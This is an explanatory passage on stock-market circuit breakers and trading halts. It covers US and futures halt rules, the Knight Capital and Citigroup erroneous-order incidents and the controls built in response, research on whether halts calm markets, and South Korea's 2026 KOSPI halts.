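The market-wide circuit breaker responds to the size of a fall, regardless of its speed, because its reference price stays fixed all day at the S&P 500's previous close. If the index closed at 5,000 yesterday, trading stops for 15 minutes when it reaches 4,650, a 7 percent fall. Trading stops for another 15 minutes at 4,350, or 13 percent down, and for the rest of the day at 4,000, or 20 percent down.

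The first two thresholds no longer apply at or after 3:25 p.m., so a 15 percent fall at 3:30 would not stop trading. The SEC's reason is that the market needs an orderly close at 4:00. The 20 percent threshold applies at any time.

The SEC approved these rules in 2012. According to the Federal Register (2011), an advisory committee had recommended most of the changes after the Flash Crash, including shorter halts, new percentages and the switch from the Dow to the S&P 500. Kelley Drye's *SEC Approves SRO Proposals to Address Extraordinary Volatility in Individual Stocks* notes that the revision also cut the time-of-day periods from six to two. Under the new rules, a 9 percent fall in the S&P 500 at 2:45 p.m. would halt trading across the market for 15 minutes.

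The rules were first used in March 2020, when the 7 percent threshold stopped trading on four days. The halts covered more than 9,000 shares and funds and about 900,000 options series. After 15 minutes, each exchange can reopen its shares by auction, but no rule sets a deadline for the auction to finish. Since October 2020, CME has reopened the E-mini futures contract five minutes before the halt ends, so that share traders have a market price to refer to when they enter orders.

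The exchanges considered using the E-mini or a fund such as SPY to trigger halts, but kept the S&P 500. A brief shortage of buyers can be enough to make a single traded product fall, as happened to the E-mini in 2010, but is less likely to distort an average of many shares.

The halt depends on a single index calculated by one company, S&P Dow Jones Indices. The company calculates it separately at three data centers, but according to the SEC order, the index had no completely independent backup and remained a single point of failure. The company said it intended to have a separate organization calculate the index independently.

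### Price limits in futures

Futures exchanges also have price bands, which they call price limits. In November 2020, as traders assessed the US election results, futures on the Nasdaq-100 stock index rose 3.5 percent within an hour, which set off a two-minute pause, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. stock limit rules halted Nasdaq trading as futures soared*. Trading then resumed, but if the gain had reached 7 percent from the reference price, the exchange, CME, would have allowed no trades at higher prices.

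Suppose the reference price is 10,000 and the limit on the way down is also 7 percent. Traders can buy and sell at 9,300 or above for as long as they want. If the futures have fallen because of a panic, buyers will probably see 9,300 as a bargain, and the limit will have prevented some very bad trades without blocking good ones.

But if bad news has made the contract worth only 9,000, nobody will pay 9,300 for it. The limit then works like a halt for anyone who wants to sell, even though the market is open, and no auction follows to find the new price. LULD avoids this problem by pausing trading after 15 seconds at the edge of the band and then holding an auction.

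CME widened its overnight limit for futures from 5 to 7 percent in October 2020 to match the first threshold for a market-wide halt in share trading. Under the old limit, overnight futures could fall at most 5 percent, so traders could not tell from the futures price whether shares were likely to open low enough to trigger a halt.

### What each setting trades off

A threshold set too low halts trading on ordinary bad days, as happened in 1997, while one set too high may not be reached in a crash, as happened in 2010. The current threshold is a 7 percent fall, which is rare enough to avoid the first problem. A study by the exchanges found that the S&P 500 had fallen that far during the day on only 16 days since 1962, including the four days in March 2020 when trading was halted.

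For single shares, the right threshold depends on how much the share normally moves. In 2025 the quoted prices of Tier 2 company shares were nearly three times as volatile as those of Tier 1 companies. A 5 percent band would pause many Tier 2 shares unnecessarily, so they have a wider one. Even so, Tier 2 company shares priced at $3 or more accounted for about 65 percent of all pauses, though they made up 41 percent of the securities covered.

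A longer reference window lets the rule catch slower falls. With a one-minute window, a 5 percent band would catch a steady fall only if it was faster than 10 percent a minute. With a 30-minute window, the share that fell by $1 a minute would have reached its floor after about five and a half minutes. But a longer window also makes the band lag further behind the price when news changes what a share is worth, so it would cause more unnecessary pauses.

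A longer halt gives people more time to check their systems and find money to buy with, but it also traps investors who need to sell, or who have hedged a position in one market and can't adjust it in another. Regulators halved the original halts of one and two hours in 1996, restored them in 1998 for falls early enough in the day, and chose 15 minutes for the first two thresholds in 2012. Fifteen minutes is much longer than the five-second pause in the E-mini, and it gives a person enough time to make a few phone calls.

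A pause in one share lets the rest of the market keep trading, but many such pauses can interfere with a market-wide halt. A notice published on Justia (2011) raised the question of whether pauses in many S&P 500 shares could make the index out of date and delay that halt. For example, shares that make up half the index might be paused after falling 5 percent, while the other half have fallen 8 percent. The index would be down 6.5 percent and trading would continue, although the paused shares might be down 10 percent if anyone could trade them.

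The same notice raised the question of whether enough single-share pauses should trigger a market-wide halt by themselves. The exchanges reconsidered the idea after the market-wide halts of March 2020. Very few shares had paused before those halts, so the exchanges could not settle the question from the data, and they left the rule unchanged.

### Who decides, and what happens at night

An automatic trigger is fast and nobody has to take the blame for it, but it can only respond to what its designers chose to measure. LULD leaves one case, called a straddle state, to human judgment. Suppose a share's band runs from $9.50 to $10.50, the best buy order is at $9.30 and the lowest offer is at $9.80. The buy order can't trade because it is below the floor, and no seller has come down to the floor. The listing exchange may then pause the share if its trading looks abnormal.

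Automatically pausing trading in a straddle state would be a bad idea, because a straddle state often means only that few people are trading. The LULD Operating Committee counted more than a million straddle states in 2025, an average of over 4,000 per trading day.

Overnight trading relies much more on human judgment. LULD's ordinary bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. *Why 23-Hour Trading Won't Upend Securities Event Studies* (Walia, 2026) reported that five exchanges had conditional approval for a 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. session due to start on December 6, 2026. Smaller trading venues already operate at night. Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026) cites an SEC staff estimate that overnight trading made up about 0.9 percent of share volume but had grown 359 percent in a year.

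The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), issued on August 5, set temporary rules for these hours. Each share gets a price band that stays fixed all night, based on the official close and the last regular-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. The floor is 20 percent below the lower of those two prices, and the ceiling is 20 percent above the higher one. If a share closes at $50 and drops to $44 by 7:45, it can trade overnight between $35.20 and $60. For shares that close at $1 or more, the floor must be at least $3 below the lower price and the ceiling at least $3 above the higher one, so if both prices are $10, the share can trade between $7 and $13.

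Trading in a share does not pause automatically when the price hits its overnight floor. The listing exchange can stop trading if it thinks this necessary, for instance when orders keep arriving outside the band, but the share then stays closed for the rest of the session. In the SEC notice, the exchanges say this is because too few people trade at night for a reopening auction to work well.

The bands should rarely affect trading at first. Using data from an existing night venue, the exchanges estimated that the bands would affect about one security a day, usually one outside the S&P 500. National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026) reports that the new sessions generally accept only limit orders, which set the worst price a trader will take. That rules out most of the kind of market orders that traded against stub quotes in 2010.

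The overnight bands end at 4 a.m. because companies often publish news between then and the 9:30 opening, and the exchanges wanted prices to respond freely to it. The exchanges expect to propose a second version in time for the end of 2027, with bands that move when a share's price stays at the edge, and possibly narrower limits.

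## Why did halts not stop Knight Capital, and what was built for a fault inside one firm?

For about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, a large American broker, bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered. Knight lost more than $460 million. The pauses on trading in individual stocks introduced after the Flash Crash were in force that morning, but they responded to price moves, and Knight's problem was how many shares it traded. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

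### One server out of eight

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the router might send several orders for 200 shares until it had bought all 1,000.

The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone switched the function on again, it would not stop when an order was complete.

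In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on August 1. Its new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a setting attached to an order) that had once activated Power Peg. Knight installed the code in stages starting July 27, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

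On August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the flag started Power Peg on the eighth server. That server kept sending orders to the exchanges regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's systems had recorded the customers' orders as complete, but the router never received that information.

Power Peg processed 212 customer orders, which led to 4 million trades in 397 million shares, or nearly 1.9 million shares per order. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, in 74 other stocks, and would have to buy them back.

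### Why the price halts did little

Limit up-limit down was not yet running, since the exchanges had until February 2013 to install it, according to Retirement Income Journal's *The SEC approves new circuit breakers to control market volatility* (2012). The older pauses still applied to large companies, but only when a stock's price moved 10 percent within five minutes.

In 75 stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5 percent. In 37 of these, the price moved more than 10 percent and Knight accounted for over half the volume. But the trading lasted 45 minutes, and a share that rises 10 percent steadily over that time moves only about 1.1 percent in any five minutes.

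The market-wide circuit breaker was even less likely to help. Knight was buying some stocks and selling others in similar amounts, so its effects on an index would largely have cancelled out.

The pauses stopped trading in some stocks with large price swings. Mary Schapiro, the SEC's chairman, said they helped to limit the damage, in a statement quoted in *SEC* (2012), a notice from the law firm CMS. They probably protected other investors in those stocks. But when one stock was paused, the router could still trade the others, and a firm can build up a ruinous position at ordinary prices.

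Knight could not rely on the exchanges to cancel its trades either. After the Flash Crash, the SEC had set fixed rules for cancellations. A trade in a stock priced at $25 or less could be cancelled only if its price was at least 10 percent away from a reference price. According to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*, the SEC refused to go beyond these rules for Knight, and Schapiro saw no good reason to spread the cost of the firm's technology mistakes across the market.

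### The unread warnings and the wrong repair

Knight had an early warning. From about 8:01 a.m., its systems sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". A separate batch of orders, meant for trading before the 9:30 opening, had triggered these emails. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened, senior employees saw large positions building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing connected the limit to the router. The monitoring software sent no alerts, did not display the limits, and lagged when volume was high. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the large ones came from.

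If Knight's unwanted positions grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million within the first second. An automatic block at that level could have prevented almost all of the loss, though a limit that tight might also have stopped the router on an ordinary busy morning.

Knight's technology staff instead looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This was a sensible guess, because the trouble had started on the day the code came into use. But without the new code, the flag on incoming orders activated Power Peg on those seven servers as well as the one where the fault began.

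People under time pressure can easily repair the wrong thing, and in a live system a wrong repair does damage immediately. Disconnecting the router would have required no diagnosis. With the router off, the engineers could have compared the eight servers and found the one that differed without losing money as they worked.

Disconnecting would also have had a downside, because Knight handled about 10 percent of all trading in listed US shares. An engineer without clear authority might well have hesitated to do it. The SEC faulted Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

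Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million to an error in October 2011. One of its trading desks left test data in use after a weekend drill, and its system quoted prices from that data on Monday morning. Knight fixed that system but did not broadly review whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### Controls between the program and the market

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of failure, Rule 15c3-5 (the market access rule), in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that check orders before they reach the market. The controls must block any order that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, and any order that looks like a mistake because of its price or size or because it duplicates another. The chief executive must certify each year that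 the controls comply. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

Knight had controls against erroneous orders, but applied them only before orders reached the router. The 212 customer orders passed these checks because nothing was wrong with them. The error arose later, inside the router.

A pre-trade limit therefore has to come after the last program that can create or multiply orders. The SEC suggested comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it. If a customer asks to buy 500 shares, this check adds up the shares bought and blocks the next order once the total reaches 500. It requires no information about Power Peg.

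The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, sets technical standards for firms that trade by algorithm. Article 12 requires kill functionality, which means a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, so that it can cancel one program's orders and leave the rest.

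The article covers only orders that have not yet traded. At Knight, millions of orders traded during the 45 minutes, and cancelling the few still waiting would have achieved little while the router kept sending new ones. Stopping such a fault also requires blocking new orders, for example with a pre-trade limit or by disconnecting the program.

Exchanges need a kill function of their own in case a firm loses control of its systems. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires trading venues to have one and lists when they must use it.

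| Control | Where it sits | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | At the broker, between the trading program and the exchange | An order or running total above a preset limit |
| Firm's kill functionality | At the trading firm, with reach into every venue it uses | The firm's decision to cancel |
| Exchange's kill functionality | At the exchange | A request from a firm that cannot delete its own orders, erroneous duplicate orders, or a suspension |
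| Automatic trading halt | At the exchange, or across all exchanges | A price move past a threshold |

All of these controls lie outside the program that decides what to trade. Power Peg's original safeguard was part of its trading code, and Knight disabled it by accident while changing that code for another purpose. That change would not have disabled a separate limit. Wang and Saxena likewise recommend keeping loss limits for AI trading agents outside the language model.

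### Citigroup's $444 billion order

Citigroup had many more of these controls on May 2, 2022, when a trader in London tried to sell $58 million of European shares. The order screen accepted either a dollar value or a number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order totaled about $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks in 13 countries.

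The *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, one of the two British regulators that fined the firm, explains why the trader did not notice. The trader checked a field that normally showed the order's value, but a data feed was down, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by minus one instead of by the price. The field showed minus 58 million, which was the number the trader expected except for the minus sign.

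The notice gives these amounts, in rounded figures:

| What happened to the order | Value |
|---|---|
| The trader entered it | $444 billion |
| Limits that the trader could not override blocked part of it | $248 billion |
| The algorithmic trading system rejected a further part | $7 billion |
| Controls in that system suspended more while it was selling | $163 billion |
| Citigroup sold shares before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

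The trader could override many of the other limits. The software listed 711 warnings in one box, showed only the first 18 without scrolling, and let the trader dismiss with a single click every warning that could be overridden. One of them was about the order's total value, but because of the missing data it showed only that the value could not be found. A second box showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

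The main limit that the trader could not override was $2 billion per stock, so hundreds of orders could each stay below it and still total $196 billion. A limit on the whole basket would have stopped all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the London desk had not.

Another control suspended selling in a stock once its price had moved a set percentage since the order arrived, but it suspended only eight orders. Staff had raised the threshold from 5 to 15 percent in the turbulent markets of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

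The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave. The desk covering for it received 284 alerts about large orders and did not pass them on, though it phoned other desks and checked the newswires to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). That team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after it ended.

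The trader found the mistake at 9:07, while checking another system, and needed several attempts to cancel the order. It had been trading for nearly 14 minutes by the time it was canceled. Citigroup could have canceled the order throughout that time, but nobody had realized that it should. The firm lost $48 million on the trades, and the two British fines came to about £62 million.

### What the exchanges' halts did

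An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4 percent within five minutes of Citigroup's first sales. On Nasdaq's Nordic markets, the drop lasted about seven minutes before prices returned to roughly their earlier level, according to Nasdaq Stockholm (2024). If the Nordic drop began with those first sales, it ended before the trader discovered the error.

Nasdaq Stockholm had volatility guards that halt single stocks, according to BloombergQuint's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades*. *Citigroup sales hit European stock markets with flash crash*, a reposted press report and a weak source, says that Nasdaq halted large stocks such as Kone and Stora Enso and that Euronext, which runs several other exchanges, also suspended trading temporarily. It also says that Sweden's main share index still fell almost 8 percent.

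The halts may have given buyers time to return. But Citigroup's own controls were suspending many of its orders during the same few minutes, and some buyers would have noticed the low prices without the halts, so the recovery is weak evidence that the halts helped.

Trading venues also set their circuit breakers very differently, even for the same instruments. Market turmoil had recently shown this when the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, issued guidance on setting circuit breakers in 2023, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA publishes supervisory briefing on the calibration of circuit breakers* (2023). In *ESMA puts forward expectations towards effective circuit breaker implementation*, Hungary's central bank (MNB) names the 2022 flash crash as one reason for the guidance.

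Fortune (2022) reported that Nasdaq had found no fault in its own systems. Nasdaq did not cancel any of the trades, so Citigroup, like Knight, had to accept the consequences of its mistake.

### Who has to know what

An exchange that receives a very large sell order usually can't tell whether it is a mistake, because a pension fund that means to sell may send the same order. But the firm that sent the order can compare it with what its customer or trader intended. If Knight's router had made this comparison, the firm could have caught the fault before prices moved much.

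Unlike a halt, a kill switch depends on that kind of knowledge. In the 2010 Flash Crash, a kill switch would have had no obvious target, because the main programs were doing what they were set up to do.

The two controls work best in sequence. A halt stops the damage while firms look for the fault, and a kill switch then removes the faulty program before trading resumes. The halt has to last long enough for firms to do both. Citigroup took nearly 14 minutes to cancel its order, and Knight's router ran for about 45. A five-minute pause in a single share would have ended long before either firm had fixed the problem, and the faulty orders could have started again when the share reopened.

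## Do halts calm markets?

European share prices recovered after exchanges halted trading during Citigroup's faulty sale in 2022, but they might have recovered without the halts. Nearly every halt raises the same doubt, because exchanges stop trading only when prices are already moving unusually fast.

Suppose a share normally moves about 0.1 percent a minute. In a panic it moves 1 percent a minute until a circuit breaker pauses trading, and afterwards it moves 0.5 percent a minute. Volatility (the size of price movements) is then half what it was in the minutes before the pause, but still five times what it is on an ordinary day. Neither comparison measures how much the share would have moved at that moment without a pause.

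Researchers can estimate whether halts calm markets by comparing halted falls with equally sharp falls that no halt interrupted. If volatility drops to, say, 0.3 percent a minute after the uninterrupted falls but stays higher after the halted ones, the halts have probably delayed the return to normal. Economists call this comparison of changes in two groups a difference-in-differences design. It works only if the groups are alike in other respects.

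A near-miss design needs less matching. If a rule pauses any share that falls 5 percent, shares that fell 4.9 percent and 5.1 percent had probably traded similarly that morning, so a later difference between them probably comes from the pause. But a result for falls of around 5 percent might not hold for a fall of 30 percent.

A halt can also improve one aspect of a market and harm another. Besides volatility, researchers usually measure the spread, the gap between the best prices to buy and to sell, which is a cost of trading. They also measure price discovery, or how quickly the price comes to reflect what traders know.

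### The four American halts of March 2020

The market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading in American shares four times within ten days as Covid-19 spread. The exchanges reviewed the episode at the SEC's request, with advisers from investment and trading firms. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives these times, and these falls in the S&P 500 from the previous close:

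| Date | 15-minute halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.01% down | 7.6% down |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.58% down | 9.5% down |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.18% down | 12% down |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.83% down | 5.2% down |

Each halt began when the index was down 7 percent, and it later fell further each time. On March 9 and 12 it rose before falling again. On March 16 it reopened lower, recovered during the day, and dropped again in the last 35 minutes after President Trump said the virus might not be under control until July or August. On March 18 it kept falling after the halt and then rallied.

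On three of the four days, the market had been open for less than six minutes when trading halted, so there is hardly any earlier trading to compare with. On March 16, the index crossed the threshold one second after the opening, when most of its stocks had not yet completed an opening auction.

The halts reached some markets later than others. CME learned of each one on a conference call and manually halted trading in its stock-index futures about a minute later. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime. Options exchanges later cancelled about 5,000 trades that had arrived after the halts began.

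Trading restarted without much trouble. Every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The reopening auctions were smaller than a normal opening auction, but on the three days with early halts, the opening and reopening auctions together handled about as many shares as a typical opening auction in January 2020. Individual stocks that paused again soon after the restart had more often risen too fast than fallen too fast.

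The working group concluded that the halts "appear to have had the intended effect of calming volatility", without causing harm. Its main evidence was that second-to-second movements in quoted prices shrank soon after the reopening auctions. The report contradicts itself on how far volatility fell. In the analysis, volatility settled near the level of other turbulent days that spring, and only exchange-traded funds came close to January's level. In the conclusions, the working group wrote that volatility fell to near January's level, without limiting the claim to exchange-traded funds.

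The working group compared the halt days with January and with other days that spring, but not with equally bad days when trading continued. Volatility usually drops after the first minutes of a frantic morning, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the calm came from the halts. The exchanges were also evaluating their own safeguard.

The working group also looked for a magnet effect, in which prices accelerate toward a halt threshold because traders rush to act before the halt. It found no evidence of one at 7 or 13 percent, mainly because the index settled at levels that had little to do with either threshold. On March 11 the index fell 6.07 percent before reversing, and on March 16 it stopped short of 13 percent. But a magnet effect concerns how fast prices fall as they approach a threshold, so where they settle later is weak evidence either way.

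March 18 is a better test, because the market fell for about two hours before its loss reached the 7 percent that triggered the halt. In most groups of securities, the orders waiting at the best prices between 12:50 and 12:55 were about as large as in January. If sellers had been rushing to sell before the halt, they would probably have used up many of those orders. This is some evidence against a rush, though it comes from a single afternoon.

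The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, also studied the four halts and found that returns stabilized, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after trading resumed. According to its press release, which DerivSource reprinted, traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports a less favorable result from a difference-in-differences analysis of the same four halts. Volatility and spreads rose immediately after markets reopened. But trading volume also rose, and the halts particularly supported purchases of the shares that had fallen the most. The study concludes that the halts helped to stabilize the market, so it gives more weight to the return of buyers than to the initial rise in volatility and spreads.

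Researchers have trouble finding a comparison group for a market-wide halt because it stops trading in every American stock at once. They have to use another day or another market, and few other days resemble a halt day such as March 16, 2020.

### Pauses in single shares

Single-share pauses are far more common, so researchers have more cases to match. In *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2017) studied 195 of the 1,513 pauses on Nasdaq between June 2010 and June 2014, keeping only those with enough trading on either side to measure. They compared these with 1,755 price moves of more than 5 percent within five minutes in the same shares between January 2009 and May 2010, before the rule existed. They matched the moves to the pauses by direction, with nine moves for each pause.

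After a pause, volatility was about twice as high as after matched moves without a pause, and it stayed high for about 30 minutes. Spreads were about 20 percent wider for the next hour. The researchers concluded that pauses postpone volatility and add to it, but they also found that price discovery improved during the pause. The abstract of the published version, *How effective are trading pauses?* (2019), reports both results.

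These effects appeared before trading stopped. Volatility was higher than in the comparison group for the half hour before a pause, and spreads were already about 10 percent wider 45 minutes before one. Hautsch and Horvath attribute this to traders expecting a pause, which fits the magnet effect. That is plausible for the last few minutes, but a pause depends on about five minutes of prices, so it is hard to see how traders could expect one 45 minutes earlier.

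The two groups may have differed from the start. Until April 2013 a pause required a 10 percent move, so some of the comparison moves were too small to have triggered one. Larger moves probably come with more volatility whether or not trading pauses. The researchers checked that spreads, volume and volatility were similar in the two periods overall, but the extreme moves could still have differed.

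*Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a study from the EU regulator ESMA, examined halts on European venues between April and December 2016 in a much larger sample of 10,000 financial instruments. After a halt, volatility was significantly lower and spreads were wider, but price discovery did not suffer. If the study compared volatility after a halt with the minutes before it, some of the drop would have happened anyway.

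They also looked at shares that trade on several venues, where a halt on the main exchange leaves smaller venues open. In 2010, American sellers had responded to New York's slow mode by moving to other venues. In the European data, by contrast, trading on the smaller venues fell drastically, because investors waited for the main exchange's auction to set a price. The researchers call this a "hidden" circuit breaker. A halt can therefore affect venues it doesn't formally cover, provided that traders depend on the halted exchange for prices.

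*Effectiveness of Trading Pauses* (Kasahara and Yamada, 2026) is the newest study and has the strongest design. It covers the 500 most valuable companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2014 to March 2021. If the opening auction would move a share's price past a limit, the exchange delays trading in that share. The exchange widens the limit every three minutes, and trading starts as soon as enough opposing orders bring the price within the limit. About 9 percent of openings were delayed, 77,528 in total, and the median delay was three minutes.

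The Tokyo limits are fixed amounts in yen, which creates something close to an experiment. Suppose the limit is 30 yen for every share priced between 1,000 and 1,500 yen. A share at 1,010 yen can move about 3 percent before it pauses, while one at 1,490 yen can move only about 2 percent. If overnight news moves both by 2.5 percent, only the second pauses. A share's price within this range has little to do with how volatile it will be that morning, so researchers can use the distance to the limit to separate the effect of the pause from that of the news.

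Kasahara and Yamada used the distance to the limit to estimate the effect of a pause, and found that it lowered volatility over the next 30 minutes by about 31 percent and narrowed spreads by 7.6 basis points (hundredths of a percent). A plain comparison of paused and unpaused shares makes pauses look harmful, because the paused shares were more volatile afterwards. The drop in volatility shrank to about 10 percent for a half hour that began 90 minutes after the opening. It also held for the 100 largest companies, and a near-miss comparison around the prices where the yen limit changes gave similar results.

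Pauses helped less in the conditions of a crash: when the share had fallen overnight rather than risen, when the whole market had moved a lot, or when the share had been volatile the day before. Kasahara and Yamada also left out openings with another pause in the same share within 30 minutes, which removes some of the cases in which the first pause failed to calm trading.

### Why the results conflict

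| Study | Volatility afterwards | Spread afterwards | Price discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hautsch and Horvath (Nasdaq) | About double for 30 minutes | About 20% wider for an hour | Better during the pause |
| Guillaumie and colleagues (EU venues) | Lower | Wider | Not harmed |
| Kasahara and Yamada (Tokyo) | About 31% lower for 30 minutes | 7.6 basis points narrower | No detectable difference once trading starts |

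None of the three studies found lasting damage to price discovery. The results lean toward wider spreads, including those from the market-wide study with a comparison group. The studies disagree about volatility, which is harder to resolve because the two with the clearest comparison groups found opposite effects.

The Nasdaq and Tokyo studies partly measure different things. Hautsch and Horvath compared a market that had a pause rule with the same market before the rule, so their estimate includes anything traders do because they know a pause is possible. All the shares in the Tokyo study traded under the same rule, so that study isolates the effect of one more pause. Both could be right, because a rule could make traders nervous whenever prices move sharply while each pause still calms the share it stops.

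The pauses also differed. A typical Tokyo pause followed a move of 1.5 to 3 percent, came at the opening, and ended as soon as the orders balanced. American pauses followed moves of about 5 or 10 percent, interrupted continuous trading, and lasted five minutes. Kasahara and Yamada add that the American rule mostly pauses small, thinly traded shares. But Hautsch and Horvath kept only actively traded cases, which tilted their sample slightly toward large companies, so company size may not explain much.

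The Tokyo study is the more convincing of the two on the effect of a pause itself, because it does not depend on matching events from different years. But it covers short delays after modest overnight news, and a flash crash is much more like a violent fall in the middle of the day. For those falls, the best available comparison suggests that pauses do not calm markets in the first half hour, though its comparison group has real weaknesses.

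### South Korea's ten halts in 2026

South Korea has recently had more market-wide halts than the United States had in March 2020. The Korea Exchange stopped trading on its main market, the KOSPI, for 20 minutes on November 6, 2026. It was the tenth halt of the year, according to a report by the news agency Yonhap in The Korea Times, *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). The halt on March 4 had been only the seventh ever on the KOSPI, according to The Korea Herald's *Kospi, Kosdaq tumble for 2nd day on Iran war jitters*.

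A halt begins when the KOSPI index stays at least 8 percent below the previous close for one minute. The American market-wide rule has no such wait. Further thresholds are set at 15 and 20 percent, and the last one ends trading for the day. UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026) explains that traders can cancel orders during the 8 and 15 percent halts but can't enter new ones. A ten-minute auction follows before continuous trading resumes, so a 20-minute halt interrupts normal trading for about half an hour.

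The exchange also has a milder measure, the sidecar, which it uses when index futures move sharply. A sidecar suspends program trading (computer-driven orders linked to index futures) for five minutes while ordinary share trading continues. On June 26, a fall of more than 5 percent in KOSPI 200 index futures triggered one. Because a sidecar stops a whole class of automated orders rather than one firm's program, it is one of the closest things in share trading to a pause for machines alone.

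Sidecars did not prevent the larger halts in March and June. On March 4 the exchange suspended program trading at 9:06 a.m., and the index still reached the 8 percent threshold about two hours later. The fall could have been faster without the sidecar, but it had causes other than program trading, and a five-minute suspension was evidently not enough to stop it.

After the full halts, prices went in different directions:

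| Date | Halt began | KOSPI around the time of the halt | Later the same day |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | 11:19 a.m. | 8.1% down | As much as 12.65% down; 9.65% down at 2 p.m. |
| June 26 | 12:10 p.m. | 8.19% down | 6.71% down at 2:42 p.m. |
| October 15 | 12:38 p.m. | More than 8% down | 7.57% down at the close |
| November 6 | 9:03 a.m. | 8.55% down | A sidecar against program selling at 9:34 a.m. |

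The level at the March halt comes from *Korean stocks plunge 8%, circuit breakers triggered* and the June figures from *Kospi triggers circuit breaker after plunging more than 8%*, both in The Korea Herald. Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026) gives the size of the November 6 fall and reports that the sidecar came shortly after trading resumed. Half an hour had not ended the pressure on prices, at least that morning.

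The two partial recoveries are weak evidence that halts calm markets. A halt usually begins near the index's low for the day, so even random movement afterwards will often leave the index somewhat higher. The March 4 halt preceded the largest intraday fall on record at the time, but nobody knows how far the index would have fallen if trading had continued.

Repeated halts don't show that halts fail either. Investors were worried about demand for memory chips on June 26, and about whether the US midterm elections would slow the construction of AI data centers on November 6. A 20-minute halt in June couldn't have prevented the sell-off in November. Yonhap counted the June halt as the fifth of the year (The Korea Herald, *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall*) and the October halt as the ninth (The Korea Times, *Tech rout triggers trading halt for KOSPI stocks for 20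 minutes*, 2026). The KOSPI lost about 40 percent between the closes of June 25 and November 5, despite five halts.

Falls large enough to trigger a halt had happened only a few times before on the Korean exchange, but they became almost routine within a year. The threshold had not changed, but the market had become much more volatile, partly because so much of its value lay in two chipmakers, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix. Finding out whether the halts helped would require a study comparing these days with days when the index fell about 7 percent but never reached the threshold, and even then ten halts would be a small sample.

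### What arrives during a halt

The best evidence of what halts do comes from the orders traders send during them. Kasahara and Yamada could see every order in Tokyo. During a pause, most limit orders opposed the price move, with traders offering to buy after a fall and to sell after a rise. Many of them offered better prices than the auction would otherwise have cleared at, which pushed the price back. Market orders more often reinforced the move, but there were fewer of them.

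By the time trading began, about 14 percent of the initial price move had reversed. The reversal was about 16 percent after rises and 12 percent after falls, perhaps because buying in a falling market is riskier.

Hautsch and Horvath found similar behavior during pauses on Nasdaq, but a different outcome afterward. Traders cancelled about 70 percent of the orders they placed during a pause, compared with more than 80 percent at other times. More than half of these orders were still in place when trading resumed, so most were probably serious offers. After sharp falls, though, prices tended to steady during the pause and fall again when it ended.

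A halt helps when a price has fallen only because buyers were scarce. Guillaumie and colleagues explain that a halt can make trading more volatile afterwards if traders have learned that a share is worth less, because the price still has to reach its new level when the market reopens.

Most falls have both causes. On March 13, 2020, Toyota's shares were due to open in Tokyo at 5,850 yen, down from 6,309 yen the day before. The exchange delayed the opening for nine minutes while new orders came in, and trading began at 5,926 yen. The delay reduced the 459-yen fall by 76 yen. The rest probably reflected how traders expected the pandemic to affect Toyota's profits, and a longer delay would not have changed that.

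## When do halts make things worse?

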